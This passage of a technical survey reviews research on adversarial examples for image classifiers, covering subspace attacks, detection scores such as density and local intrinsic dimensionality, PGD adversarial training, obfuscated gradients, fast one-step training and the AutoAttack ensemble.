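The adversarial region generally has as many dimensions as the image, 784 for MNIST. If a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it still does after any small enough change, so the region extends in every direction around that point. The figure of 25 is the number of perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of size 5 fools both networks, not the dimension of the region. GAAS also considers only directions partly aligned with the gradient. With 44 directions, each has a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient, roughly four times the typical value for a random direction in 784 dimensions.

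The number of directions found also depends on the search method. On the same fully connected network, a method that searched only inside the linear piece containing the image found an average of 2.58 directions, of which 0.45 transferred. Someone using only that method would have concluded that the region was narrow and the two networks had little in common. GAAS may also miss directions that become useful only where the boundary curves, so its count is best read as a lower bound.

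Tramèr and colleagues found similar numbers on data other than images. For DREBIN, a malware dataset in which every feature is either 0 or 1, they adapted JSMA to put the most useful features into separate groups of at most ten. Because the groups share no features, flipping one group changes the input in a direction perpendicular to flipping another. On average, 42 groups each fooled the first network when flipped, and 22 of those also fooled the second.

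### Attacks confined to random subspaces

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, picked directions at random and restricted PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, to searching within them. In one experiment, PGD could change only a random subset of an image's pixel values. On a ResNet-50 classifier of ImageNet photographs, which has 150,528 input values, the success rate fell sharply only when the subset contained fewer than about 10% of those values.

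Let V be the set of allowed perturbations and X the whole input space. Under an ℓp budget, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ε·(dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent is 1 under ℓ∞ and 1/2 under ℓ2. An attacker who can change only 1% of the pixel values therefore needs a budget 100 times as large under ℓ∞, or 10 times as large under ℓ2, to succeed as often as one who can change them all.

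A linear classifier gives the same formula. The ℓp distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖q, and if the attacker can change only some features, only the weights of those features count. A random tenth of the features contains, on average, a tenth of the sum of |wᵢ|^q, so the norm shrinks by a factor of about 10^(1/q) and the distance grows by the same factor. In the three-feature classifier, an attacker restricted to one random feature has a weight of 4, 2 or 1. The average is 7/3, a third of the total of 7 under ℓ∞, so the attacker typically needs a perturbation about three times as large.

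The formula fails under ℓ1, where the distance depends on the single largest weight and a random subset of features either includes that feature or doesn't. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, it fitted networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Godfrey and colleagues see this as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly.

This is better evidence about the region than a count of directions chosen by an attack, because the subspaces were random. But it still depends on PGD finding the adversarial examples inside them. Godfrey and colleagues noticed that with some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the edge of the ball, so the real budget was well below the stated ε. They had to set the step size according to the number of steps in each attack and, under ℓ∞, the number of dimensions. Otherwise they would have mistaken a limitation of PGD for a property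 of the networks.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) give a theoretical account for ℓ2 in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. For fairly smooth classifiers, they prove lower bounds on the share of inputs that an attacker can fool within such a subspace. The bounds depend on how much of the gradient the subspace captures and how far the inputs are from the boundary.

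They cite SimBA, an attack that succeeded on over 98% of ImageNet images while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. A random subspace of that size captures about a tenth of the gradient's length. An attacker can do better by choosing the subspace from gradients measured on many images. A subspace at right angles to the gradient would be much worse, because small changes within it hardly affect the score. Results from random subspaces describe the typical case, which may be far from the subspace a determined attacker would choose.

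### How the stopping rule changes density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial attacks push images off the data manifold, the thin set of images that could occur naturally, and proposed two scores to detect this.

The first score is a density estimate. It compares φ(x), the activations of the network's last hidden layer, with those of the training images in class t, the class that the network assigns to x:

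density(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²) over training images xᵢ in class t

The constant σ sets how close a training image must be to contribute much to the density. An adversarial example that the network classifies as a cat should have a low density if its activations in this layer do not resemble those of real cats.

For the second score, uncertainty, Feinman and colleagues ran the network 50 times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and measured how much the outputs varied.

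They calculated both scores for examples from FGSM, JSMA, the ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM-A stops as soon as the network makes an error, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the AUC of a detector that combines the two scores. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy image, so guessing gives 50%.

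| Attack | Average ℓ2 size | Uncertainty higher than original | Density lower than original | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.74 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| BIM-A | 0.48 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| BIM-B | 2.14 | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| JSMA | 3.45 | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ0) | 2.70 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

BIM-A and BIM-B use the same update rule, but BIM-A stops at the first error and BIM-B keeps going. The network they attacked classified only 0.57% of each version's images correctly. BIM-B's average perturbation was more than four times as large as BIM-A's, yet only 4.0% of its images raised the network's uncertainty, compared with 83.4% for BIM-A. Uncertainty here means how much the network's outputs vary when some of its units are switched off. BIM-A's images lie near the decision boundary, where switching off a few units can change the answer.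 BIM-B's lie deep inside the wrong class, where the network gives the same wrong answer whichever units are off, and its outputs vary even less than they did on the original photograph.

A researcher would conclude from BIM-A's examples alone that the adversarial region has high uncertainty, and from BIM-B's that it has low uncertainty. Both kinds of point exist around the same images. The difference was smaller on MNIST, where the share of examples with raised uncertainty fell from 99.2% for BIM-A to 60.7% for BIM-B.

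### Properties that did not hold up

Density at least fell under every attack in the table, so it looked like a more dependable sign. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores, against the ℓ2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image.

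The two studies used different versions of the attack and different networks, so it is hard to tell which caused the reversal. The network may matter more, because density again detected Carlini–Wagner examples well, with an AUC of 91%, in a later test on a 12-layer network like the one Feinman and colleagues used.

Another supposed property of adversarial examples, their unusual use of the last principal components, turned out to come from the dataset. These components are the directions in which training images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the earlier finding on MNIST and traced it to the digits' blank borders, where pixels hardly vary and attacks add faint marks. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and normal images.

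Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one attack. One of the ten methods trains an extra network to spot adversarial examples from the classifier's internal activations. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary images as adversarial.

The uncertainty detector performed best, catching 75% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack to evade it. Their first attempt, which added the uncertainty score to the objective, mostly failed because the score was hard to optimize with gradient descent. For the second, they averaged their usual loss over several copies of the network, each with different units switched off. If an image fools all the copies, the network will probably also classify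 it consistently when the detector switches off a different set of units.

This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. The average ℓ2 size of the changes rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where they were becoming visible, and by a factor of five to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where they were still imperceptible. Adversarial examples with low uncertainty therefore exist, but they are further from the original image than the ones a minimum-norm attack returns. Similarly, when the attack penalised low density on MNIST, it found examples that passed the density detector at an average size of 3.81.

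A single adversarial example that lacks a property is enough to show that the property does not hold throughout the adversarial region. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images in general. The distance between an adversarial example and the original image is still informative, because a detector that forces the attacker to make changes five times as large makes the attack harder.

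### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a score based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius r is proportional to r^m, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2^m. If data points fill the space evenly, one can find m by counting the points within each radius.

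Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of x is

LID = limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r approaches 0

If F(r) is proportional to r^m, this ratio is exactly m. In practice there are too few points to take the limit, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k)·Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

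The estimate is high when all the neighbours are nearly the same distance away. Ma and colleagues took a random batch of 100 ordinary images, measured distances in the activations of each layer, and used the nearest 20 or 30 neighbours. A simple classifier then combined the estimates from all the layers into one detector.

"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" (2018) predicted that adversarial examples would have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than real images, because an attack can move an image in any of the input's dimensions, while real images vary in far fewer. The measurements supported this, especially in the network's last layers. But LID was estimated from each example's distances to neighbouring ordinary images, so it doesn't directly measure the dimension of the adversarial region. A point that is merely isolated also gets a high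 value.

Suppose the data lie on a line, with points 1 and 2 units away from x on either side. The distances are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the estimate is 2.9, which is too high because there are only four neighbours. If x moves 3 units off the line, the distances become 3.16, 3.16, 3.61 and 3.61, and the estimate rises to 15.2. It rises because x is farther from the data, which are still one-dimensional.

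Ma and colleagues compared LID with density and uncertainty on CIFAR-10. In one test they trained each detector on examples from the attack it would be tested on, and in another only on examples from the fast gradient method (FGM), the family of one-step attacks that includes FGSM. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Score | Training examples | FGM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
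| Density | Same attack | 64.9 | 68.4 | 98.7 | 85.8 | 91.4 |
| Density | FGM only | 64.9 | 69.2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| Uncertainty | Same attack | 70.5 | 81.6 | 97.3 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Uncertainty | FGM only | 70.5 | 81.7 | 2.7 | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| LID | Same attack | 82.4 | 82.5 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| LID | FGM only | 82.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 93.3 |

Detectors using LID outperformed those using other scores on every attack when they were trained on that attack, and a LID detector trained only on FGM still detected the other attacks well. Ma and colleagues inferred that the regions reached by different attacks have similar dimensional properties.

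The 2.7% AUC for uncertainty follows from BIM-B's stopping rule. An AUC that far below 50% means the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. It had learned from FGM examples to flag high uncertainty, whereas BIM-B's examples have lower uncertainty than ordinary images. A detector trained on BIM-B learned the reverse rule and scored 97.3%.

### LID and attack confidence

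Ma and colleagues had tested LID against the Carlini–Wagner attack only at κ = 0, where the attack stops at the boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, repeated the test with κ up to 40. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 89% of the examples at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10 and 40% at κ = 40, even though they had trained it each time on examples made with the same κ.

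Training the detector on a mixture of examples made with five values of κ made it worse. It caught 45% of the examples at κ = 0, about half as many as before. If adversarial examples shared one characteristic range of LID, a more varied training set should have helped.

Lu and colleagues also tried the elastic-net attack, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. This attack finds many adversarial examples during its search, and the rule for choosing which one to return affected the detection rate. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 65% of examples when the attack returned the one with the smallest ℓ1 distortion, but only 43% when it returned the one with the smallest combined ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalty.

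The detector also did badly on transferred examples, though some of the lowest figures are misleading. It caught only 1% of Carlini–Wagner examples made on another CIFAR-10 network at κ = 0, but the network under attack classified 96% of those images correctly, so there was little to detect. The result for MNIST at κ = 40 is more serious, because the detector caught only 36% of the examples and the network classified only 5% correctly.

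Ma and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive attack that added LID to the Carlini–Wagner objective, and the attack failed in at least 95.7% of attempts on every dataset. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that the detector misses high-confidence examples made without any knowledge of it, and that accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the defence in place falls to 5% for ε = 0.031 under ℓ∞. The adaptive attack had failed to find examples that a simpler attack routinely produces. However, Ma and colleagues had presented LID as a way to describe adversarial examples, not as a finished defence, and had left attack confidence to future work.

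Researchers still use intrinsic dimension to detect adversarial examples. Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measure it on the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. They report detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10, including against Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They find that adversarial examples have a lower dimension than ordinary images, whereas Ma and colleagues found a higher one in activations. These results are compatible because they concern different spaces, so a "dimension of adversarial examples" means little unless the space is named. Razmjoo and colleagues define the gradient using the image's correct label, which a detector in use would not normally have.

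### Does depth explain transfer?

Kurakin and colleagues had found that FGSM's adversarial examples transferred between ImageNet networks somewhat more often than BIM's, and suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the network they are run on. A simpler explanation would be that FGSM's examples go further past the decision boundary, since an example that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's.

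There is good evidence that adversarial examples transfer more often when they lie deeper past the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance to the boundaries of several MNIST models along the same directions. In the direction of an adversarial example, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and a second network's was within about 0.32 of that. Going 20% further than needed to fool the first network should therefore often be enough for an example to transfer. When the second network had gone through adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still well within their budget of 5. Raising κ also makes Carlini–Wagner examples transfer more often. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of examples that transferred by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the original network rose by less than 1%.

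If depth also explained the difference between FGSM and BIM, FGSM's examples should lie deeper in the wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues measured depth indirectly by recording how often the correct class dropped out of a network's five highest-scoring classes, which takes a larger change in the scores than an ordinary error. The table gives these figures for attacks on one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 and for transfer to a second copy of the network. The third attack is BIM aimed at the least likely class.

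| | FGSM | BIM | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class outside the top five, original network | 46% | 76% | 94% |
| Correct class outside the top five, second network | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Transfer rate of successful examples | 56% | 46% | 13% |

The attacks rank in the opposite order from what depth would predict. The iterative attacks pushed images further into the wrong class on the original network but did less damage to the second one. BIM ran for a fixed number of steps here, like BIM-B, so early stopping can't be the reason. Depth affects how well one attack's examples transfer, but it does not explain the difference between these attacks.

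The remaining differences are in the length and direction of the perturbation. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, while BIM's steps partly cancel. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the average ℓ2 size was 2.74 for FGSM and 2.14 for BIM-B. BIM also recalculates the gradient at every step, so its perturbation can depend on details of the original network that the second network doesn't share.

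*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) provides some evidence that direction matters for transfer. The team that won both attack tracks added momentum to BIM, so that each step follows a decaying sum of all the gradients so far instead of only the latest one, and this greatly improved transfer. Averaging should remove some of the quirks of a single gradient. However, momentum probably also lengthens the perturbation, because pixels change direction less often and more of them reach their limits. An experiment that held the ℓ2 size fixed would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

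Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which the direction of a perturbation alone determines which model it fools. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that they had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but the quadratic model learned to rely on it. Ordinary one-step examples still fooled the linear model, and flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. An attacker had to add the two perturbations to fool both.

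## PGD, hidden gradients and attack ensembles (2017–2020)

Most of the experiments so far attacked a network with fixed weights, so every attack searched the same adversarial region around each image. Adversarial training changes that region by teaching the network to classify adversarial versions of the training images correctly, which moves the decision boundary. Early attempts with FGSM had mixed results. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined precisely what such training should achieve and used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

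### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from a random point in the ℓ∞ cube around the image and then repeats a signed gradient step:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Π is a projection that returns the allowed image nearest to its input. Under ℓ∞, it is the same as Clip in BIM. PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start, which lets an attacker run PGD many times on one image and count a success if any run fools the network.

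On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 scale and used steps of 2, with seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven steps move a pixel by at most 14, so a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range can't reach the other end, 16 away.

Adversarial training then becomes a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

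Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget problem that FGSM, BIM and PGD approximately solve, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack returns. If the maximum loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network. But PGD only gives a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss on PGD's examples doesn't guarantee robustness unless PGD gets close to the maximum.

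Danskin's theorem implies that if δ* is the worst perturbation for the current weights, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss at x + δ* also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a ReLU network's loss isn't smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

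The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images.

### Networks trained with FGSM and with PGD

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a simple network and one with layers ten times as wide. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classified correctly at ε = 8:

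| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

When tested only with FGSM, the wide FGSM-trained network looks far more robust than the PGD-trained one, with 95.1% accuracy compared to 56.1%. Under 20 steps of PGD, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy falls to 0.0%, while the PGD-trained network's is 45.8%. FGSM training had taught the network to handle the single point that FGSM computes for each image, but left it no more robust elsewhere in the cube than an ordinary network.

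PGD training also made networks more resistant to adversarial examples made on other networks. Mądry and colleagues made PGD examples on an ordinary wide network and tested them on independently trained ones. A second ordinary network classified 0.0% of them correctly, an FGSM-trained network 56.5% and a PGD-trained network 86.0%, close to its accuracy on unaltered images. Examples made on another PGD-trained network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 64.2%. PGD training therefore seems to have removed most of the adversarial examples that ordinary networks share, but PGD-trained networks still had some in common with each other.

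### Do different starting points give the same result?

The loss has many local maxima, so it is hard to tell whether PGD comes close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the cube, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. Along the line joining two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Tramèr and colleagues' method for counting perpendicular directions would have missed these, because it considers only directions partly aligned with that gradient.

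Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the similar losses that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network robust to PGD would be robust to every such "first-order" attack.

Their own results show one weakness in the argument. Two maxima with similar losses can lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, in which case only one of them counts as an error when robust accuracy is measured. On their PGD-trained MNIST network, 40 steps from one random start left 93.2% of digits correctly classified. Using 20 starts lowered this to 90.4%, and taking 100 steps from each of 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%.

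Restarts also can't find maxima that gradients never lead to. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver to show that PGD can miss many adversarial examples.

The conjecture also depends on the loss function. On the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss made little difference, and accuracy after 30 steps was 46.8%. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran an improved version of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 89.48% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.00% when it used a loss based on differences between logits, although both attacks use only gradients. PGD with cross-entropy is therefore a good proxy for first-order attacks on networks trained against it, but not on networks in general.

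How the loss changes during an attack is not a reliable guide to robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every PGD step on small classifiers of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks more clearly.

### Runs that go round in circles

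More steps don't always help PGD. Doldo and colleagues found in 2025 that when PGD fails on an image, it has often begun to revisit the same points. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each point determines the next, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same sequence forever.

Suppose an input with two features is at (0.5, 0.5), ε is 0.1, and the loss rises steadily towards (0.53, 0.7), which lies outside the allowed square. Starting from the input with steps of 0.04, PGD moves to (0.54, 0.54), (0.50, 0.58) and then (0.54, 0.60), where projection stops the second feature at its limit. The first feature keeps stepping over 0.53, so the run alternates between (0.50, 0.60) and (0.54, 0.60). The highest loss in the square is at (0.53, 0.60). If the network made errors only very close to that point, this run would never find them, however many steps it took.

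Doldo and colleagues saw such cycles only on the surface of the cube. Cycles of two points were common, and longer ones appeared more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Stopping a run as soon as it repeats a point reduced computation by up to 96% on some models without changing the measured robust accuracy. A run that cycles has failed, but a different start or a smaller step could still succeed.

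### Label leaking

FGSM training has another odd effect, visible in the CIFAR-10 table: both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM's examples than on unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet and called it label leaking. They trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and another on examples from a single step towards the least likely class, then tested each with the attack used in its training. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

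| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Step towards least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

FGSM needs the correct label to compute its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues think the resulting change to the input is so simple and predictable that the network learns to recognise it and infer the label. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. In their experiments, label leaking disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label and with iterative attacks, whose outputs are more varied.

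That explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true label. The paper argues that leaking is a natural result of training on one-step examples.

Label leaking can also be too small to notice. In Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier, at most 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked, fewer than the number of errors FGSM caused.

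One-step training that avoided the leak was still ineffective against stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on single steps towards the least likely class, and it classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack at ε = 16. Under the iterative version of the attack, a network trained in the same way classified 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

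Because one-step training is so much cheaper than PGD training, researchers kept trying to make it work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work if FGSM starts from a random point in the cube. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD |
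|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Each FGSM training run took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. An exact solver confirmed the robustness on MNIST networks small enough for it to check. At ε = 0.1, it verified 96.8% of digits as robust for a network trained with randomly started FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

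The two results of 0.00% came from what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD rises for part of the training and then drops abruptly to zero, even on the training images. They could rescue some of these runs by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it fell. This raised the final PGD accuracy of the first network in the table from 0.00% to 38.86%, although its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%.

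The collapse is an extreme case of overshooting. FGSM's full step lands beyond the adversarial examples, and training on that point does not penalize the network's errors between it and the original input.

It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied. Without it, FGSM changes each pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network is never trained on perturbations of intermediate size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that a random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter, because FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances.

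If we ignore the limits on pixel values and assume that the gradient's signs don't depend on the start, a step of ε leaves half the pixels at the edge of their ±ε range and the other half evenly spread between their original value and the edge. The perturbation's root-mean-square length is then √(2/3), or 82%, of FGSM's usual length. A step of 1.25ε gives 89%. A step of 2ε moves every pixel to the edge of its range, which gives 100%, and the random start failed at that step size in the table.

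This result fits both explanations, because a step of 2ε also removes the intermediate values. But the length explanation also predicts trouble at larger budgets, where even a shortened step is long. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD attack for FGSM training with a random start, and 30.65% for PGD training.

Later experiments suggest that the random start mainly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes networks trained with FGSM without a random start, switching to PGD for a few batches whenever they collapsed. They collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust, so a random start is not essential if the trainer has another way to recover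 from a collapse.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Defensive distillation was not the only defence that hid useful gradients from attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined how common such gradient masking was among new defences. It covers nine that the 2018 ICLR conference had accepted, all of which claimed, without a formal proof, to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on what it calls obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from the defence's design:

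| Type | What goes wrong | Defences | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A component such as rounding has no useful derivative, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong | 3 | 0%, 0%, 5% |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the image or network at random, so one gradient reflects only one random draw | 2 | 0%, 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The image passes through a very long computation, and the gradient becomes too small or too large to use | 2 | 9%, 55% |

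In each case, the attackers needed a usable gradient. To get one, they replaced the component that hid the gradient with a smooth approximation, averaged gradients over many random draws, or searched over different variables. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, with a 45% success rate. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and their published claims held up. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

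One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its designers wrote a special attack and used it for both adversarial training and testing. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without any encoding. The designers' attack had therefore produced training examples that were too easy, and testing with it did not reveal the model's weakness.

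*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
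- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

A competent attack should produce none of these signs. With an unlimited budget, for example, an attacker can always replace the image with one from another class. The original results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign, since examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67% while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%.

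In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only two or three percentage points. But adversarial examples made on ordinary networks still fooled the new ones, which is a sign of hidden gradients. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training makes gradients small and erratic without eliminating the adversarial regions, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training.

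Attacks can also fail because of how they are implemented. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examined the PGD code in four widely used libraries. All four returned the last point of a run, even if that point was classified correctly and an earlier one had been misclassified. An image could then count as robust although the attack had already found an adversarial example for it. Pintor and colleagues propose automatic checks for this and five other failures, including shattered gradients and attacks that stop before the loss has levelled off. They caution that passing every check does not rule out a stronger attack.

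### The four members of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often overestimated robustness. They attributed this to having to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first two members use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole cube, and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also adds momentum.

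One APGD member maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted version of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

Like the Carlini–Wagner loss, DLR becomes positive when a wrong class overtakes the correct one. Its denominator makes it independent of the logits' scale. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 2 and 0, DLR is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves DLR at −0.6, whereas the Carlini–Wagner loss changes from −3 to −300 and the cross-entropy gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent.

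The third member, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it approximates the decision boundary linearly and searches for a short path across it. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, not its gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

APGD with cross-entropy runs once. The targeted DLR attack and FAB each run nine times, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Each of these runs takes 100 steps, and Square Attack is allowed 5,000 queries.

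Changing the loss strengthened PGD more than changing the step size. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. APGD, which adapts the step size, lowered these to 54.00% and 49.46%, and reached 48.53% with the DLR loss. For networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the three losses differed only marginally. Doldo and colleagues, however, report that APGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse.

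### How far the published figures fell

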